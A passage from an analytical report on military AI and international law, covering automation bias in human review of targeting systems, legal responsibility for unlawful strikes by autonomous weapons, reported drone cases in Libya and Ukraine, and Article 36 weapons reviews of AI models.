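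In both cases people could have held fire, but they had little information apart from what came from the system they were supposed to check. Agreement between batteries helps only if their errors have different causes. If each battery independently reports a false missile once in 100 tracks, both will do so on the same track once in 10,000, but if the same interference affects both, the second report adds almost no information.

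The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times, while allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Even a system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

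Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to step in. A general who asked him for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the airspace had "atrophied".

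### Experiments on human review

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest early experiment on national security decisions. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong and was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to 25% among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Because some of the advice was correct, these figures measure how willing people were to defer, not how often they were wrong.

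In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

| Response to the AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
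| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates automation bias because the percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so differences the adjustment missed may also explain it. The second row may overstate distrust, since some people who kept their first answer may simply have been sure of it.

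Everyone in these two experiments answered before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who receives a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. A study of 27 radiologists, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how strongly a machine's answer can influence people. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the inexperienced, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Answering first does not fully protect against this influence. In two simulations of decisions to kill, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that random advice from a robot reduced accuracy by about 20%, even though participants had already made their own identifications.

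*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the most realistic test of targeting software, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system that proposes targets for a person to decide on. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same research, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers instead of software. The article reports no automation bias but warns against relying on a single study. This comparison shows that personnel did not trust software more than colleagues, but it does not measure how often they would catch a mistake by either.

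Weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' is closer to a proportionality judgement than identifying aircraft is. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them such a dilemma. Advice to minimise total deaths, even though more civilians would die, led 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human to change their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot was no more persuasive than the human, but many of the cadets changed their judgements easily.

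Fatigue and time pressure affect how well people know when to doubt themselves. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel who searched sonar images for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. When software marked possible targets, their accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that time pressure worsened the effects of automation bias but did not make it more frequent.

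These results may differ because the task and the people matter more than the mere presence of AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like their real work. The military results give some reason to think trained personnel are less credulous than critics fear. But how people identify one aircraft in a classroom is a poor guide to how an officer handles the two-hundredth name on a list late in a shift.

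### Lavender and AI-assisted targeting

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published allegations by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. They said it scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the report's central claim that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. They allegedly did this knowing the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' claims.

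The Israeli army said that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

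The army's statement and the allegation could both be true, because a person can make the formal decision and still check almost nothing. If the 10% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these errors, because a civilian man would pass. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Checking such a long list carefully would therefore require far more reviewers.

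It also matters whether the fault lay with the reviewers or their orders. Training might help an officer who has automation bias, meaning too much trust in the software. But if superiors have accepted a 10% error rate and ordered quick approval, the officer is following policy. The legal question in both cases is whether those who planned or decided on the attack did everything feasible to verify the target. If they had intelligence files and time to read them, approving the target after a glance would be very hard to defend.

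Public evidence on more recent conflicts deals mostly with speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Ukraine also uses software such as Delta to combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

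Faster preparation need not mean poorer judgement, since staff who spend less time collecting data could spend more time examining it. But these accounts omit how long anyone reviewed a target, how many proposals they rejected and how many strikes hit the wrong object. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI recommendations that they must answer for but cannot fully audit. It adds that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard.

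### A human decision with less checking

Decision-support systems fall largely outside the rules that states have written for autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target. The description that the GGE adopted in September 2026 excludes weapons that attack targets a person has chosen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the American directive on autonomy in weapons also doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The ordinary rules on attacks still apply, but without a special review or list of control measures to back them up.

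Rules written only for autonomous weapons can put stricter controls on the safer of two attacks. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to an isolated air-defence site after confirming that only enemy radars transmit there. Nobody approves the final target, but people have verified everything the weapon is likely to hit. In another attack, an officer approves a name from a list after 20 seconds. The officer has personally chosen the target but may have verified nothing. The rules would cover the first attack but not the second.

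The problem also affects proportionality assessments. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that officials may come to treat a statistical output as a legal assessment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and argues that it can make civilian harm seem normal. The danger is plausible, but a casualty estimate can also improve a commander's judgement. It replaces that judgement when the commander does not ask what it leaves out, such as a family that moved into the building that morning.

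For supporters of a ban, this means that requiring a human in the loop would not be enough. A treaty could forbid weapons that select people as targets and still allow software to produce thousands of names for hurried officers to approve. Advice can also change or displace the judgement it is meant to assist, which weakens Asaro's argument that any machine good enough to replace a person's judgement could advise that person instead.

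The evidence is equally a problem for governments that rely on existing law and offer assurances that people retain judgement. The Patriot crews were present, had authority and followed their rules. An official's statement that a human made the decision does not show whether that person had the time and information to make it well. The ICRC's idea of control over effects fits this evidence better, because control then depends on what the user could foresee and limit. Applying it still requires finding out what users know when they approve a strike.

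### What might help

The evidence for training is encouraging but limited. Hawley recommends giving operators difficult cases that teach them when the system is likely to be wrong. After 2003 the Army added situations like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The cadets in the West Point study did respond sensibly to one kind of information, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

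Explaining software's recommendations to operators can improve their judgment or mislead them. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the recommendations reduced distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The Carnegie article reports that more detailed information closed the gap between trust in software and trust in intelligence officers. That is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify the extra trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

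Commanders can also take authority away from a weapon's operators. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley thought this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more enemy missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

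Other measures have to come before a military buys the system. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. For similar reasons, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Certification could reveal an interface that hides reasons to doubt the system, though it would not stop an officer from hurrying.

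To measure how much its reviewers contribute, a military could run an exercise and plant known errors among the targets that software proposes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers approve all the correct ones. If they catch 20 of the errors, about 8% of the approved targets are still wrong, compared with 10% without review. If they catch 90, the figure falls to about 1%. Rejection rates from real operations cannot measure this contribution on their own, because a low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking.

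Such exercises should reproduce the workload, deadlines and fatigue of a real campaign. They could also test whether reviewers catch more errors when they record their own assessment before seeing the machine's than when they do so afterwards. Kahn and colleagues did not compare the two. Running a tightly limited autonomous weapon through the same scenarios would show whether human approval makes an attack safer than careful limits set in advance.

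## Who answers for an unlawful strike?

An operator who approves a target after a glance, or a commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall, may kill civilians without meaning to. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody could then be held responsible for the deaths. Whether they are right depends on the kind of responsibility. International law can hold a state responsible without finding any individual guilty, but to convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must prove what that person intended and knew.

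### The state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it is bound by a 1907 Hague convention that contains nearly the same rule. Under the general law of state responsibility, a claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached one of its obligations. When a soldier launches a munition, the launch is the state's act, however much the munition does by itself afterwards. States also answer for omissions, such as failing to supervise or train their forces.

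A civilian death does not prove a breach, however, because an attacker who took every feasible precaution may have obeyed the law. In their 2021 report for SIPRI, Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways a government might use a weapon's complexity to escape responsibility. It could argue that there was no breach because nobody could have foreseen the accident. Or it could admit a breach but plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible.

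The plea of force majeure is weak, because the law denies it to a state that helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A military that fields a weapon it knows to be unpredictable has assumed that risk. A claim that the strike was an accident is harder to rebut. A state is presumptively responsible for effects its agents could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not, but some governments and lawyers think "true accidents" generally fall outside the rule. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, and others have therefore proposed strict liability, under which a state would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

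States sometimes pay compensation without admitting a breach. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and no one from the ship stood trial. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice on behalf of the victims' families, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Families can seldom sue a foreign state themselves, because states usually have immunity in other countries' courts.

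### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high bar for convicting individuals. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", a phrase the ICC's appeal judges interpreted in 2014 as virtual certainty. That excludes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed).

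Few users are likely to program an autonomous weapon to hit civilians on purpose. Boulanin and colleagues expect that the usual fault will be failing to take precautions, such as not finding out what else in the area matches the target profile. IHL treaties do not clearly make that failure a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the failure can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but a country that has not written that crime into its own law may have no basis to prosecute.

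In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I covers recklessness but not mere negligence. States have disagreed about this interpretation.

| Basis for a conviction | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|
| Making civilians the object of attack (Additional Protocol I) | Yes, on the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading |
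| Launching an indiscriminate attack (Additional Protocol I) | No, the attacker must know that it will cause excessive civilian harm |
| Intentionally directing an attack against civilians (Rome Statute) | No, on the ICC's reading of Article 30 |
| Launching a clearly excessive attack (Rome Statute) | No, the attacker must know that it will cause such harm |
| A military commander's failure to prevent or punish (Rome Statute, Article 28) | Even negligence about subordinates' crimes can be enough, but a subordinate must have committed one |

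In the invented example, a radar-hunting munition on a short search of 400 square kilometres hit a civilian object instead of the radar about 57 per cent of the time. If a commander knew that figure, launched anyway and killed civilians, a court that accepts recklessness could convict, but one that requires virtual certainty probably could not. A narrow reading of "wilfully" therefore leaves commanders freer to take risks with weapons they do not understand.

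### One strike, five possible defendants

Suppose that this munition mistakes a van carrying a civilian weather radar for its target and kills the two meteorologists inside.

| Who | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Operator | An intention to attack civilians, or knowledge that the munition would hit them; before some courts, recklessness |
| Commander | The same state of mind when ordering the launch, or failure to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime |
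| Programmer | Deliberate help with somebody's crime |
| Manufacturer | In a civil court, usually a defect that caused the deaths and a legal duty towards the victims |
| State | That its forces launched the munition and broke a rule on attacks |

The operator has a defence if they honestly believed that only enemy radars were transmitting in the area, because that belief rules out intent even if it was careless. Operators who trust their equipment too much will often honestly believe this.

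A commander who ordered the launch can be guilty in the same way as the operator. Article 28 also makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if the operator made an innocent mistake, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The article would apply if operators kept launching munitions into areas they knew to be full of civilians and the commander ignored reports of it.

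A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but the programmer may have finished work years earlier, in peacetime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A programmer who secretly set the software to attack ambulances would meet that test, but one who failed to account for weather radars would not. Some governments want developers to answer for negligent or reckless design. Boulanin and colleagues think this may require new rules for people who contribute long before the attack.

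The ICC tries only natural persons, so it could charge the manufacturer's executives but not the company itself. Civil suits can also fail. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the companies that had built the Vincennes's combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It reasoned that people whom the armed forces attack in combat cannot sue the makers of the weapons, even if the attack was a mistake.

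The state is the most likely of the five to answer for the strike on the van. A claimant could point to the wide search area and the failure to look for civilian radars without having to show which officer was to blame for either.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known version of the critics' argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asked who could fairly be blamed. If the programmers had warned that the machine might make its own choices, he thought, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander did not order the bombing and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only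 if someone can be held responsible for deaths like these, so using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, so it does not apply to a Harpy, which only matches signals. For a more independent machine, his critics point to the decision to launch it. If commanders can predict what the weapon will do, they answer for it as they would for a shell. If they cannot, launching it near civilians may itself be reckless, and possibly an indiscriminate attack.

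The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned this way about a much cruder weapon. In 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, had rockets with cluster warheads fired at Zagreb from near the limit of their range, killing seven people. The tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from that distance, and treated their use against a crowded city as evidence that Martić had wilfully attacked civilians. It also had evidence that he meant the attack as retaliation, so the case does not show that firing an inaccurate weapon is always enough to prove wilfulness.

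This reply works for a weapon known to be erratic, but not for one that has passed thorough tests and then makes a rare mistake. Nobody was reckless in launching it, so nobody is guilty. The same thing happens with ordinary weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The US military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16, but concluded that there was no war crime because nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

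Sparrow could answer that in Kunduz there were people whose choices investigators could examine and punish. If software had identified the building, some of the human errors would have been malfunctions instead. This seems right, and it is a reason to expect autonomy to widen an existing gap in criminal law. But that does not make every use of an autonomous weapon wrong. If a weapon makes mistakes less often than a crew would, fewer civilians may die, even though nobody can be blamed for a larger share of the deaths.

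### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Three reported cases are often cited as the first killings by autonomous weapons. The oldest concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had hunted retreating troops in 2020 with remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, which were programmed to attack without a data link. The panel described what the drones could do, but not a particular autonomous attack or anyone killed in one. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve an attack. Common Dreams (2021) cautiously wrote that the drone "might have been used autonomously" against people.

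The claim about Bakhmut is more definite but comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who described the attack at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public on 10 June. By Kokhanovskyy's account, ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed at least two Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

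Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know, but he also sells drone technology. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported the story as an arms maker's claim. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such weapons. A former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets by itself. His statement makes the story more plausible but does not confirm it.

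Even if it is true, it does not necessarily describe a crime, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets. If the drones really attacked everything in the area, the legality of the attack would depend on what the people who chose the area knew about it, and on what the drones would have done to a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. Those people made a decision that a court could judge, but evidence of it would be hard to find, because drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

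The Zaporizhzhia case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that it had been autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons that Ukrainian investigators gave:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
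- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the drones.
- The data on the minicomputer were not encrypted, and included terrain images and code showing which types of target the drone had learned to recognise.

The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone on a fixed course to programmed coordinates would look the same. The code is the best evidence that the drone was meant to choose its own target. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones, and the newspaper's article did not picture the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed the finding of autonomy to what "experts believe". A Norwegian news agency report, carried by Digi.no in *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, mentioned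 the Ukrainian findings but still said nobody had confirmed that a weapon that picks out and attacks people without human involvement exists.

The case is also a poor example of a responsibility gap. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was meant to pick out a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the tank. If the station was a civilian object, the people who chose it may have committed a war crime before the software selected a target. If the station was supplying Ukrainian forces with fuel, the issue is whether those people should have expected excessive civilian harm. The ICC can try Russians for war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory, although Russia is not a member. Prosecutors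 would have to find out who chose the station and what they knew about it.

### An enforcement gap

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, cited both Ukrainian cases in an op-ed published as the CCW's Review Conference opened. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises his argument that current proposals neglect weapons that operate unobserved and without human control. He calls the idea of a human soldier making a deliberate choice an increasingly "obsolete legal fiction". He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

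He overstates how far the law depends on that soldier. A state can be responsible even if nobody deliberately chose to kill the victims. Under the December 2025 draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit can itself be the violation.

His case is much stronger on enforcement. The draft's accountability clauses leave each state to investigate incidents through its own "internal mechanisms". They do not provide for outside inquiry or compensation, or require anyone to keep a record of what the weapon detected or why it attacked. A government could investigate a strike, conclude that an unforeseeable malfunction caused it and end the investigation, and nobody outside the government could check that conclusion.

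Boulanin and colleagues suggest on-board recorders and written records of decisions. A recorder may not survive when its munition explodes, and the enemy may recover it if it does. Records made before launch are more dependable. They could show who authorised the attack, the search area, the time limit, the target profile, the software version and the intelligence about civilians. For the weather van, they would show whether anyone had looked for civilian radars, which is most of what a court would need to tell carelessness from an accident.

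Of the two remedies Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes, duties on states look more useful. Strict liability would be one way to enforce them, since a claimant would need to prove only whose weapon it was and what harm it did. The usefulness of company liability would depend heavily on which company it covered. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered hardware showed its module, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. It denied selling the modules in Russia and said it could not trace those that pass through resellers. The firm that trained the drone to recognise propane tanks had far more influence over the attack, but if it is Russian, the victims' families would probably have to sue it in Russia.

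## Does the law restrict developing AI, or only using it?

Most rules of IHL apply once somebody plans an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies earlier, while a state is still developing a new weapon, so it is the main basis for saying that IHL restricts the development of AI. It requires the state to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful, but does not require it to stop development if so.

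### Article 36, phrase by phrase

The duty falls on each "High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined the Protocol, and not on armed groups or companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) goes through the rest of the wording and applies it to AI.

A state must make its determination in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, takes "study" to include research that a state pays a company or university to do. A review at that stage can be brief but should become more thorough once development starts. "Acquisition" covers purchases. A state that buys a munition abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. "Adoption" means entry into service, when a short review may be enough if the earlier ones were thorough.

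The article covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, along with its integral parts. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones. In Buchan's view, an old weapon counts as new once someone has changed it significantly.

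The state must ask whether international law, including human rights and environmental law as well as IHL, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every way someone might misuse it. Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so reviewers mostly have to identify the circumstances in which a weapon would be unlawful. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

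About 175 states have accepted this duty by joining the Protocol, but it is doubtful that customary law binds the other states to it. States agreed to a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which supports treating the duty as customary. But fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Only two of them, the United States and Israel, are outside the Protocol. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects custom. Israel praises reviews but doesn't call them a customary duty.

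The ICRC also argues that states must review weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to "ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36. It would require a review before a military fields a weapon, not while it is studying one, and the review would check compliance only with IHL. So even if the argument succeeds, it would not restrict development by states outside the Protocol.

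No outside body checks the reviews, and states usually keep them secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many states do them well. Some governments have become more open about their procedures. Australia published its guide in 2024 and has convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, including a third in Geneva in March 2025. Governments take part voluntarily and describe their review procedures, but these descriptions do not show whether a particular weapon passed an honest review.

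### Taking a target-recognition model through a review

Suppose a defence ministry wants to put an image-recognition model in a munition so that it can find enemy self-propelled howitzers without a radio link. The model and the munition form one weapon, and the ministry must review them together. A standing committee or a single official could conduct the review. Buchan thinks even a commander in the field may conduct one, but doubts that commanders would have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI.

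The reviewers first check whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon. None does, so they turn to the general rules, including the ban on weapons that nobody can aim at a military objective. For that they need answers to practical questions:

- Where will the munition search, for how long, and can anyone call it off?
- Which images did the engineers use to train the model, and what was missing from them?
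- How often does the model mistake each kind of civilian vehicle for a howitzer, and does the rate change at night or in snow?
- What happens when an enemy uses decoys, or when the model is unsure?

The answers take a lot of data. Suppose the reviewers want good evidence that the model mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian lorries for howitzers. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, then over *n* independent tests:

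chance of seeing no mistakes = 0.999ⁿ

This falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests, so the model would have to get about 3,000 lorries right without an error before the reviewers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below their limit. Three thousand pictures of the same ten lorries would not be enough, because the tests would not be independent.

If a hypothetical model detects 95% of howitzers when tested in a desert with little traffic, that result may be accurate but still not hold in another theatre of war.

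| | Desert trial | Busy region, same lorries | Busy region, unfamiliar lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Civilian lorries | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Howitzers detected | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Lorries mistaken for howitzers | 1 (1%) | 50 (1%) | 150 (3%) |
| Share of detections that are civilian | 1% | 34% | 61% |

In the middle column, the model is as good as it was in the desert, and a third of its detections are wrong only because there are so many more lorries. In the last column, it is also more likely to misidentify a lorry, because its training data did not include these lorries. Reviewers can allow for heavier traffic if they know how much to expect, but they need new tests for unfamiliar lorries.

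Buchan also warns that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". The quoted claim is too strong for the conditions the tests covered, since a model does not get thousands of independent cases right by luck. The danger is that nobody knows in which other conditions the model will work. If it has learned to recognise howitzers partly by the tracks they leave in sand, testers will not discover this in desert trials, and the model may fail on a paved road.

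Reviewers can attach conditions to a weapon's use. If experts cannot adequately explain, predict or secure a system, Buchan suggests limiting it to defensive use or stable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout. If no such condition is workable, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Buchan describes an armed unmanned vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would pass these limits on to commanders, who would still have to judge each attack. Commanders must be able to forecast a weapon's effects to control them, and they have little basis for doing so without such test results.

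### When retraining calls for a new review

Armies will want to update the howitzer model, for example after the enemy starts using a new camouflage. States differ on whether this requires another review. The British defence ministry has said that any change in a system's use or capability requires one. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. Buchan thinks continuous review goes too far and that only material changes should require another review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be material.

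His test is reasonable for a drone's frame but harder to apply to a neural network. Engineers might add only a few hundred pictures of camouflaged howitzers, and the retrained model might then make new mistakes about lorries. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effects. It would be safer to rerun all the original tests after every update, including those on civilian vehicles. A full review would follow if any result got worse, or if the military wanted to attack a new kind of target or fight somewhere the tests had not covered.

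Recent guidance supports this. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, written for a 2025 conference series, argues that states may have to adapt their usual approach to AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws lessons from reviews of cyber weapons about when a learning system should trigger a new review. The *AutoPractices toolkit* arranges its advice by stage, from before development to a final stage in which the military reviews a system again and decides whether to reuse or retire it.

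### Models and components that are not weapons yet

A company that trains a general-purpose model to write code and interpret images is not making a weapon, even if it expects armies to become customers. Article 36 applies once a state studies the model for use in war. Buchan reaches the same conclusion about surveillance software that a state develops for its police, which the state must review as soon as it sees a military use for the software.

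By the time a ministry considers a commercial model for targeting, the company has already chosen the training data and the design. The ministry's reviewers may be unable to find out what the data contained unless the contract gives them that right. Human Rights Watch told governments in June 2026 that the way companies license military AI creates new difficulties for transparency and accountability, and asked for shared good practice on testing and legal reviews. A ministry should also ensure that the supplier cannot replace the reviewed version with a newer one.

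Whether decision-support software needs review is less clear. Buchan considers Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as possible militants, a means of warfare because it helps soldiers find people to attack, even though officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would need no review. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a list-making program like Lavender.

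Reviewing such a program would be worthwhile because reviewers could set conditions for the people who use it. They could require that officers have time to read the intelligence on each name, or approve the program only for targeting buildings, not people.

Sensors and software that only supply data to a weapon are the hardest to classify. The Netherlands and Switzerland review a targeting sensor together with the missile if the sensor is a critical part of the missile system. Buchan applies the same idea to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, and counts all of it as one weapon because an unbroken series of steps leads from detecting a rocket to firing at it.

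Aurel Sari thinks the GGE's 2026 description of autonomous weapons could extend reviews much further. The description is based on what a combination of components can do, so he argues in EJIL: Talk! that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might need a mandatory review simply because it *may* supply data to an autonomous weapon. Sari is unsure whether states intended this.

The GGE's description does not amend Article 36, and a state can keep using the narrower Dutch and Swiss test. In a large sensor network, reviewing every camera as a weapon would waste effort on equipment that rarely affects an attack, but a review that ignored the cameras could miss the source of a fatal error. Reviewers could instead specify which sensors may supply targets to a munition, and test the munition with the worst of them. A new type of sensor would then need testing before anyone connected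 it to the munition.

### What binds a private developer

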